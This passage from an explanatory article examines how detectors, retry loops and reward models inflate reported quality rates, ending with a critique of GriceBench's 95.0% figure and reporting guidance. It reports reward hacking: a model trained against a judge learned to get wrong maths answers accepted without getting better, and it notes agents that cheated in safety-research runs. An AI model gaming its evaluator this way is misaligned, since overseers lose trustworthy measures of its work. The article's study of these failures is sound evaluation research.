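The post-training results in the top two rows are averages over three runs, while r and f come from one of those runs. The model became no better at maths, but the judge accepted its wrong answers much more often. Correcting the new pass rate with the values of r and f from before training would give an accuracy of about 92% instead of 20%.

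The problem came from the judge rather than the training method. When Zhou rewarded answers that matched the answer key, the judge's pass rate didn't become inflated, and accuracy rose by 3 points. Using three judges from different model families didn't help. Training on answers that all three accepted raised the share of wrong answers that passed all three from 41% to 73%.

Zhou deliberately made the experiment harsh by having the model answer without reasoning, to keep its accuracy low. When the model reasoned first and started at 84% accuracy, the gap after training was only about 9 points. The result also varied by chance. In a repeat with Gemma 3 12B, three of five runs showed the inflation. Maths problems have an answer key that can expose this kind of failure, but a generator trained to satisfy a detector of broken maxims would need human readers to check its outputs.

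### Overoptimisation

Graded scores can do more harm than the yes-or-no retry loop, in which the true rate rises towards a limit and stays there. Developers train or filter language models with reward models, which predict how much people will like an answer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that true quality can rise and then fall when reward models are used this way.

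Human ratings would have been too expensive, so a large reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the human raters. Its preferences served to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues then used the smaller models to pick the best of n answers, or to train the generator by reinforcement learning, and checked the results with the large one. For picking the best of n, a simple formula fitted the true score:

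true score = d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Here d measures how far selection has shifted the outputs from what the generator would normally write, and α and β depend on the reward model. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. d grows very slowly with the number of drafts n, from about 0.8 for 4 drafts to 2.4 for 1,000 and 3.2 for 60,000, so picking the best of a few drafts optimizes fairly weakly against the reward model.

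Random errors in the small reward model would explain why the true score rose less than predicted, but not why it later fell. Gao and colleagues show that errors wouldn't cause a fall if they were independent of quality and reasonably well behaved. The small model probably misjudged the highest-scoring answers in some more systematic way. Larger reward models and more training data made the problem less severe.

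*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models, picking the best of up to 8,192 answers, to measure how much more optimisation a detector can withstand when it has more training data. The highest true gain grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons in the training data. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase, raises √(log M) by only 40%. A developer whose pipeline optimises more than its detector can withstand would therefore need far more labels to make much difference. Both studies used a large model in place of people, so they don't show where the peak would be for human judgements.

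### Tuning prompts against the score

Gozel notes that teams choose prompts by evaluator score, which has some of the same effects as training on the detector. Suppose a developer tries 20 system prompts on 200 questions each and keeps the one with the highest observed rate. If all 20 have a long-run observed rate of 85% and their random errors are independent, the winner will still score about 90% by luck. Retesting the winner on new questions removes this upward bias.

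New test questions don't help if a prompt scores well because of a flaw in the detector. For example, a detector might catch 80% of violations but wrongly flag good answers more often when they are long. With the original prompt, 85% of answers are cooperative, but the detector wrongly flags 15% of those, so the observed rate is 75%. Adding "Keep every answer under 35 words" makes some answers incomplete and lowers the true rate to 80%. It also cuts the false-flag rate to 2%, so the observed rate rises to 82%. The developer would keep the worse prompt, and testing on more questions would make them more confident in that choice.

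Dietz and colleagues report similar experience from industry, where search systems tuned to one quality score sometimes did worse on measures of user behavior, such as clicking on a result or staying on the page.

### Circular evaluation

Dietz and colleagues call any leak of the evaluator's judgements into the system being evaluated "circularity". They demonstrated it with the top 60 systems from a 2024 competition in finding passages for AI-written answers. Both people and a language model evaluator called Umbrela had judged the relevance of the passages. They re-sorted each system's results by Umbrela's grades, then compared the new rankings under both sets of judgements.

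People's judgements showed that the sorting improved the results, so the paper recommends that developers use such evaluators inside their systems. The mistake was using Umbrela to score the same systems afterwards. Twelve of them scored above 0.95 on Umbrela's judgements but between 0.68 and 0.72 on people's, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

Umbrela's ranking of the systems also became less reliable. Before the sorting, its judgments and people's differed on which system was better in 8% of pairs. Afterwards they differed in 18% of pairs, and in roughly 28% of pairs among the top 20 systems. Umbrela's good agreement with people on the original systems did not predict this drop, because few of those systems contained a language model evaluator.

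Scoring with a different detector reduces the problem but may not remove it. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, studied machine translation systems that used a quality metric to filter training data or choose between translations. They found that even a related metric the systems had not used gave strongly distorted scores to individual translations. In Zhou's experiment, training against the Qwen judge also led two other models to accept more wrong answers. The share accepted rose from 48% to 57% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 76% to 92% for Gemma 3 12B.

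An older study shows that a separate detector can also make a filtered system look worse than it is. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, tried to make a language model less toxic. One of their methods was a retry loop with up to four drafts. If none scored low enough for toxicity, the system released the one with the lowest score. They used one classifier for the loop and Perspective for the final scores, specifically to avoid using the same detector twice. (They did use Perspective to filter training data in another of their methods.)

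For non-toxic prompts, the loop cut the chance that Perspective would score at least one of 25 outputs as toxic from 44% to 5%, and adding the strictest training-data filter cut it to 1%. People also found the outputs less toxic, so the improvement was real. But after the strongest interventions, people disagreed with most of the high toxicity scores that remained. With the strictest training filter, 30% of the outputs that Perspective still scored as toxic contained the word "gay".

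By that point, lowering the score further would mostly have meant removing harmless text. The training filters had already made the model worse at predicting text about women and ethnic minorities, and tweets in African-American English. A cooperative rate could have the same problem if a detector often mistook a dialect or an indirect style for a Manner violation.

### When the gap is small

A study can measure a pipeline fairly by keeping selection and scoring separate. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) used one quality model only to choose translations, then scored them with several other metrics and, for English to Japanese, with human evaluation. A pipeline figure such as GriceBench's 95.0% is reasonable to publish if an independent evaluator confirms it.

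An accurate detector also makes the error much smaller. The next table gives the true rate after unlimited retries, when the observed rate is 100%, for a detector with an f of 5%.

| Generator's true rate before retries | r = 80% | r = 90% | r = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 76.0% | 86.4% | 98.4% |
| 85% | 96.4% | 98.2% | 99.8% |
| 95% | 98.9% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

Even a mediocre detector overstates a good generator's result by only a few points, because there are few violations for it to miss. Detector accuracy matters much more when the generator is weak. If r were above about 89%, enough retries would raise the generator with a true rate of 40% above the bare model's 85%, and the ranking that looked wrong earlier would be right.

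Anyone using this table needs the r for their generator. Iyengar found that wrong programs were more likely to pass code tests if they came from a stronger model, so r may fall as generators improve. The table also applies only when the loop discards drafts and does nothing else. If a repair model or training has changed the outputs, an r measured on the original drafts may be far too high, as it was in Zhou's experiment.

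## Testing whether a reported rate depends on the evaluator

A reported rate depends on the evaluator if another, equally careful evaluator would report a noticeably different rate for the same outputs. Developers can check for this in several ways. The easiest is to use logs that the pipeline probably keeps anyway, and the most laborious is to have people read the outputs.

### What the logs already show

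The simplest check is to report the rate for first drafts next to the rate for released outputs. Suppose a detector passes 380 of a generator's 500 first drafts (76%), and a retry loop raises this to 480 of 500 released outputs (96%). The 20-point gain is the part of the result that needs checking, because both figures come from the same detector and can't establish whether the gain is real. If 95% of the first drafts had passed, the loop could hardly have inflated the final rate.

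Developers should also report the number of attempts and the cases the loop never resolved. In this example, no draft passed for 20 prompts, even after every allowed attempt. Leaving those prompts out would raise the rate from 96% to 100%. The average number of drafts per prompt also matters, because the detector's mistakes have more influence on what gets released when there are more retries.

Software can record unresolved cases automatically. *GriceBench-Repair*, by Pushkar27, describes a repair model that attaches a fallback flag when its safeguards against degenerate (typically garbled or repetitive) rewrites fail, so a developer could count the flags. Studies can also report how many cases they exclude for other reasons. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), which tests AI agents that do safety research, reports monitoring 1,601 runs and excluding the 2.4% (about 38) in which agents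 cheated.

### The same loop for every model

If one model has a filter and a repair model, the others should have them too, with the same detector, threshold, maximum number of drafts and rule for unresolved cases. This takes computing time but no new labels. Patel, Rezende and McClain compared 22 models in 47 configurations and found that settings such as the reasoning budget mattered as much as the choice of model. They didn't test repair loops, but a loop can add ten points or more to a rate, so evaluators should control it at least as carefully as those settings.

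The same loop may still suit one generator better than another. A repair model trained on one generator's mistakes may fail to fix another's. Researchers should therefore also run every model without the loop.

### Rescoring with an independent evaluator

Another evaluator can then score the same saved outputs. It should not have been used in filtering, repairing or training the system, and it shouldn't share training labels with a detector that was.

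Two detectors trained on the same labels aren't independent, even if they are different kinds of model, because both learn the labels' mistakes. Suppose 15 in every 100 violations are fluent replies that miss the point of the question, and the training labels mark such replies as cooperative. Detectors X and Y, both trained on these labels, each miss all 15 and catch 80 of the other 85, so each has a recall of 80%.

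If X filters the outputs, 20 of the 100 violations get through, including the 15 that neither detector can recognise. Y catches only about five of those 20, whereas it would catch 16 if its errors were unrelated to X's. The two detectors would agree on most outputs, and a developer could easily mistake their agreement for confirmation. A second detector trained on GriceBench's 4,012 examples, for instance, would probably learn the same length rule as the original.

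Using models from different companies helps, but high agreement between them can't prove that they are right. In *MetaCurate*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2026) had four models from three developers judge which of two attempts at a programming task would make the better training example. Any two models agreed on 90% to 96% of the comparisons in which neither changed its choice when the order of the attempts was reversed. The models may have agreed because they were right or because they all favored a certain kind of attempt.

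A more direct test of independence is to run the second evaluator on outputs that the detector in the loop passed but people judged to be violations. If it flags a much smaller share of these than of violations in general, the two evaluators tend to miss the same violations.

A second evaluator can also detect an improvement that the first one missed. *The Best Fix Left the Faintest Trace*, a blog post about making a model less sycophantic (less inclined to tell users what they want to hear), describes a training run that looked no better than an earlier one on a metric calculated from the model's internal scores. A judge with 72 billion parameters then scored more than 20,000 generated samples and narrowly ranked the same training method best, with a sycophancy score of 0.169 compared with 0.176 for the next best method.

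### Blind human labels for outputs that passed

Any violations that the loop missed are among the outputs that passed, so people should read a sample of those. Suppose annotators label 100 of the 480 outputs that passed in the earlier example and find 14 violations. They also label all 20 unresolved outputs and find that 4 are actually cooperative. The estimated true rate is

(480 × 0.86 + 4) / 500 = 83.4%

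The 95% interval runs from about 76% to 89%. With only 120 human labels, the developer can already rule out the detector's 96%.

Annotators shouldn't know that an output passed the detector, since they may search it less carefully for faults or try harder to prove the detector wrong. Mixing in flagged drafts and other models' outputs helps hide this. The developer should also remove any trace of the repair process, such as a flag or a note naming the broken maxim.

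Studies of this size are practical. Ginn, Pauk and colleagues had expert-level annotators evaluate 105 simulated conversations about cooking, using a framework based on Grice's maxims (*A First Step Towards Dialog Simulation with Grounded Dialog Graphs*). *Improving Generative AI Student Feedback* reports a blind study in which expert evaluators consistently preferred feedback from a model trained on teachers' preferences to feedback from GPT-4o. However, preferences between two answers don't give a cooperative rate.

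### Separating the generator, the loop and the evaluator

Suppose we run two generators, each with and without the loop, and score every output with two evaluators. This gives eight rates, each covering 500 prompts. The numbers below are invented, and generator A is the one from the earlier example.

| Generator | Loop | In-loop detector | Independent evaluator | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
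| A | Off | 76% | 74% | 2 points |
| A | On | 96% | 84% | 12 points |
| B | Off | 84% | 83% | 1 point |
| B | On | 97% | 90% | 7 points |

The generator effect is the gap between A and B with the same loop setting and the same evaluator. On the independent evaluator's scores, B leads by 9 points without the loop and 6 points with it. On the in-loop detector's scores, B leads by 8 points without the loop but only 1 point with it.

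The loop effect is how much a generator's rate changes when the loop is added and the evaluator stays the same. The loop improves A by 10 points and B by 7 when measured with the independent evaluator, and by 20 and 13 when measured with the in-loop detector.

The evaluator effect is the difference between the two evaluators' rates for the same outputs. A small, steady difference would only mean that one evaluator is a little stricter. Here, the difference for A grows from 2 points to 12 when the loop is on, so half of the apparent gain depends on who is scoring:

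(96 − 76) − (84 − 74) = 10 points

The margin of error on those 10 points depends on how often the evaluators disagree about individual outputs. If they disagree on 12% of A's outputs without the loop and 14% with it, the 95% margin is about 4 points, assuming the two sets of outputs are independent.

The most misleading comparison would be between A with the loop and B without it. A leads by 12 points (96% to 84%) under the in-loop detector, but by only 1 point under the independent evaluator. When both models use the loop, or neither does, B has the higher rate under either evaluator.

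The gap between the evaluators could also widen because the independent evaluator is wrong. It might score good replies too low because of the repair model's phrasing, much as Perspective kept flagging harmless text in Welbl and colleagues' study. Human labels can show which evaluator is right. In the invented example, the human labels give A a rate of 83% with the loop, very close to the independent evaluator's 84%.

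### GriceBench's 95.0%

Pushkar27 reports a cooperative rate of 95.0% for the full GriceBench pipeline, compared with 89.1% for Mistral-7B-Instruct and 84.2% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. GriceBench's generator is much smaller than either of these models. Pushkar27 built it in *GriceBench-DPO* by adapting GPT-2 medium, a 2019 model with 355 million parameters, with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better response in each of many pairs.

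In the published code, the generator writes a reply and the detector checks it. A repair model built on T5, an older text-rewriting model, then rewrites the reply once for each broken maxim other than Relation. The code doesn't recheck the reply after these rewrites. Editing can't fix off-topic replies, so Pushkar27 recommends replacing them with one of 50,000 stored responses from Topical-Chat, a collection of conversations written by people. Some of the full pipeline's outputs may therefore be human writing rather than GPT-2's.

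| System | Reported cooperative rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium, no tuning | 83.8% |
| GPT-2 medium with DPO | 83.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 84.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 89.1% |
| GPT-2 medium, no tuning, with detector and repair | 93.0% |
| GPT-2 medium with DPO, detector and repair | 95.0% |

Publishing the rates with and without the detection and repair loop is good practice because it shows where the gain comes from. The loop added 9.2 points to the original GPT-2's rate and 11.8 to the DPO version's. DPO lowered the rate by 0.6 points without the loop but raised it by 2.0 points with the loop. The DPO version's rate is 5.9 points below Mistral's without the loop and 5.9 points above Mistral's with it.

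The loop has some influence on the DPO generator's rate even when the generator runs without it, because the generator learned partly from the repair model. Before filtering, about 1,200 of its roughly 2,800 training pairs consisted of a violation and the repair model's rewrite.

Pushkar27's documentation for the three models doesn't specify which evaluator produced these rates, how many outputs it scored, or whether Mistral and Qwen had the same detector and repair model. The 95.0% rate doesn't show whether the detector scored its own pipeline. An in-loop detector could still flag some outputs because the published code repairs each fault only once, and an independent evaluator could find the same number of faults for other reasons.

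If Mistral and Qwen had no repair loop, giving them one might remove GriceBench's lead. The loop turned about 57% of the original GPT-2's uncooperative outputs into cooperative ones, and about 70% of the DPO version's. If it repaired a similar share of the larger models' uncooperative outputs, Mistral would score between 95% and 97%, and Qwen between 93% and 95%. This is a rough guess, since the repair model might work better or worse on their replies.

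Some of the other figures are hard to reconcile. Pushkar27 reports that DPO cut Relation violations from 62% to about 10% and left Manner violations at about 64%. The detector's code counts an output as cooperative only if it has no violations, so if 64% of all outputs broke Manner, the cooperative rate could be at most 36%. The reported rate is 83.2%. The percentages may be shares of the uncooperative outputs or come from another test set, but the documentation doesn't explain them.

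It's also surprising that GPT-2 without tuning comes within half a point of Qwen, which has about 20 times as many parameters and was built to follow instructions. The 38-word limit may explain this, if GriceBench's detector or a similar one scored the outputs. Blind human labels of both models' replies would show whether they really are about equally cooperative.

The repair results raise a similar doubt. In a test on 200 examples, the repair model removed 93.0% of violations, but Pushkar27 doesn't state who or what judged the repairs. For factual errors, the repairs scored 97.8% on BLEU, which measures how closely their wording matches the reference corrections. But a draft with one wrong date already shares nearly all its words with the correction, so it would score highly even if the repair model changed nothing. The model may also have no way to look up the right date or name, because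 in the published code it receives the conversation and the draft but not the evidence.

The comparison's precision also depends on the number of outputs. The next table gives 95% margins of error for three gaps, assuming the systems' outputs are independent.

| GriceBench's full pipeline compared with | Gap | Margin, 100 outputs per system | Margin, 1,000 outputs per system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 5.9 points | ±7.5 | ±2.4 |
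| Qwen | 10.8 points | ±8.3 | ±2.6 |
| The same pipeline without DPO | 2.0 points | ±6.6 | ±2.1 |

With 100 outputs per system, chance could explain the lead over Mistral, but not the lead over Qwen. The lead over Mistral would exceed its margin of error with about 160 outputs per system. The contribution of DPO would remain uncertain even with 1,000. A paired test might give smaller margins if every system answered the same prompts.

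If each rate is a simple share of one set of outputs, the decimals rule out some sample sizes. Mistral's set can't contain exactly 100 or 200 outputs, because no whole number out of either total rounds to 89.1%. Any set of 1,000 or more would fit every reported rate, as would some smaller sets. The detector's own test used 1,000 turns, but that doesn't establish the sample size for these rates, because the test measured the detector rather than the generators.

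Anyone can download GriceBench's three models, as well as Mistral and Qwen. An outside researcher could therefore run all of them with and without the loop, save the outputs and have an independent evaluator and a few annotators score them.

### Keeping selection and evaluation apart

The examples that guide developers' choices while they build a system can't also provide a fair final score. For example, GriceBench's DPO generator ranked the better response higher in 98.7% of pairs in an early test on data like its training data, but in 75.0% of held-out pairs. Pushkar27 treats the lower figure as the official one.

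Kim and colleagues' MetaCurate separates the data more thoroughly. It searches for a filter that chooses useful training examples from thousands of recorded attempts at programming tasks. A language model proposes changes to the filter, and another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, judges which attempt in a pair would be more useful for training. The search keeps changes that bring the filter's ranking closer to Luna's choices.

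| Data | Purpose | What the proposing model can see |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration pairs | Finding mistakes in the current filter | The attempts, and Luna's choices and reasons |
| Selection pairs | Deciding whether to keep a change | Only overall counts of the results |
| 220 held-out attempts | Testing the filter's agreement with Luna on new examples | Nothing, because the search doesn't use them |
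| SWE-bench Verified, 500 programming tasks | Testing models trained on the chosen examples | Nothing, because the search doesn't use them |

Kim and colleagues don't treat the selection pairs as an independent evaluation set, because the search optimises for them. Between the third round of the search and the end, agreement with Luna rose from 0.845 to 0.912 on the selection pairs and from 0.830 to 0.896 on the held-out attempts. The nearly equal gains suggest that the filter didn't just adapt to the selection pairs.

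Using held-out examples doesn't remove the evaluator effect, because Luna also scored attempts for the filter. Any quirk in Luna's scoring could therefore raise agreement on both old and new examples. The programming tasks provide a separate check because each solution either passes or fails their tests. The trained model's average success rate on these tasks rose from 62.4% to 64.0% over the same rounds. This is weak evidence of improvement, because repeated evaluations of the same trained model typically varied by about one percentage point.

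A developer measuring a cooperative rate could divide the prompts into three sets. The developer would use the first to read failures, the second to choose the system prompt and threshold, and the third for the final score. People or an independent evaluator should do the final scoring.

The developer should also disclose whether the system could consult the evaluator while producing its answers. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo et al., 2026), a survey of AI agents that write programs for robots, finds that reports rarely state whether the agent has access to the evaluator or how often the evaluator is wrong. In one benchmark it cites, the best of 13 automatic failure detectors had a balanced accuracy of only 0.77, which is the average of its accuracy on failed attempts and its accuracy on successful ones. If the two accuracies were equal, an agent that succeeds on 40% of attempts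 and retries until the detector accepts one would have a true success rate of only about 69%, while the measured rate would be 100%.

They also cite an analysis of failed robot runs. In about a quarter of those runs, the instructions left out a success condition or conflicted with a check. The same problem arises when a chatbot fails for breaking a word limit it was never given, so a report should state such rules and whether every generator received them.

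### What to report

- The generator, detector, repair model and evaluator, with their versions, thresholds and prompts
- Any part that the evaluator or its training labels played in building or running the system
- The rates for first drafts and released outputs, from the same evaluator
- The maximum and average number of drafts, the number of unresolved cases, and how the rate counts them
- Whether every model in the comparison had the same loop
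- The number of prompts and outputs per system, with confidence intervals
- An independent evaluator's rate for the same outputs
- The number of outputs that people labeled blind, how the researchers chose them, and the resulting rate

For generator A in the invented example, a suitable sentence would be:

With the retry loop, generator A gave cooperative replies to an estimated 83% of 500 prompts (95% interval: 76% to 89%), based on blind human labels for 120 outputs. The detector in the loop passed 76% of first drafts and 96% of released outputs. No draft passed for 20 prompts.
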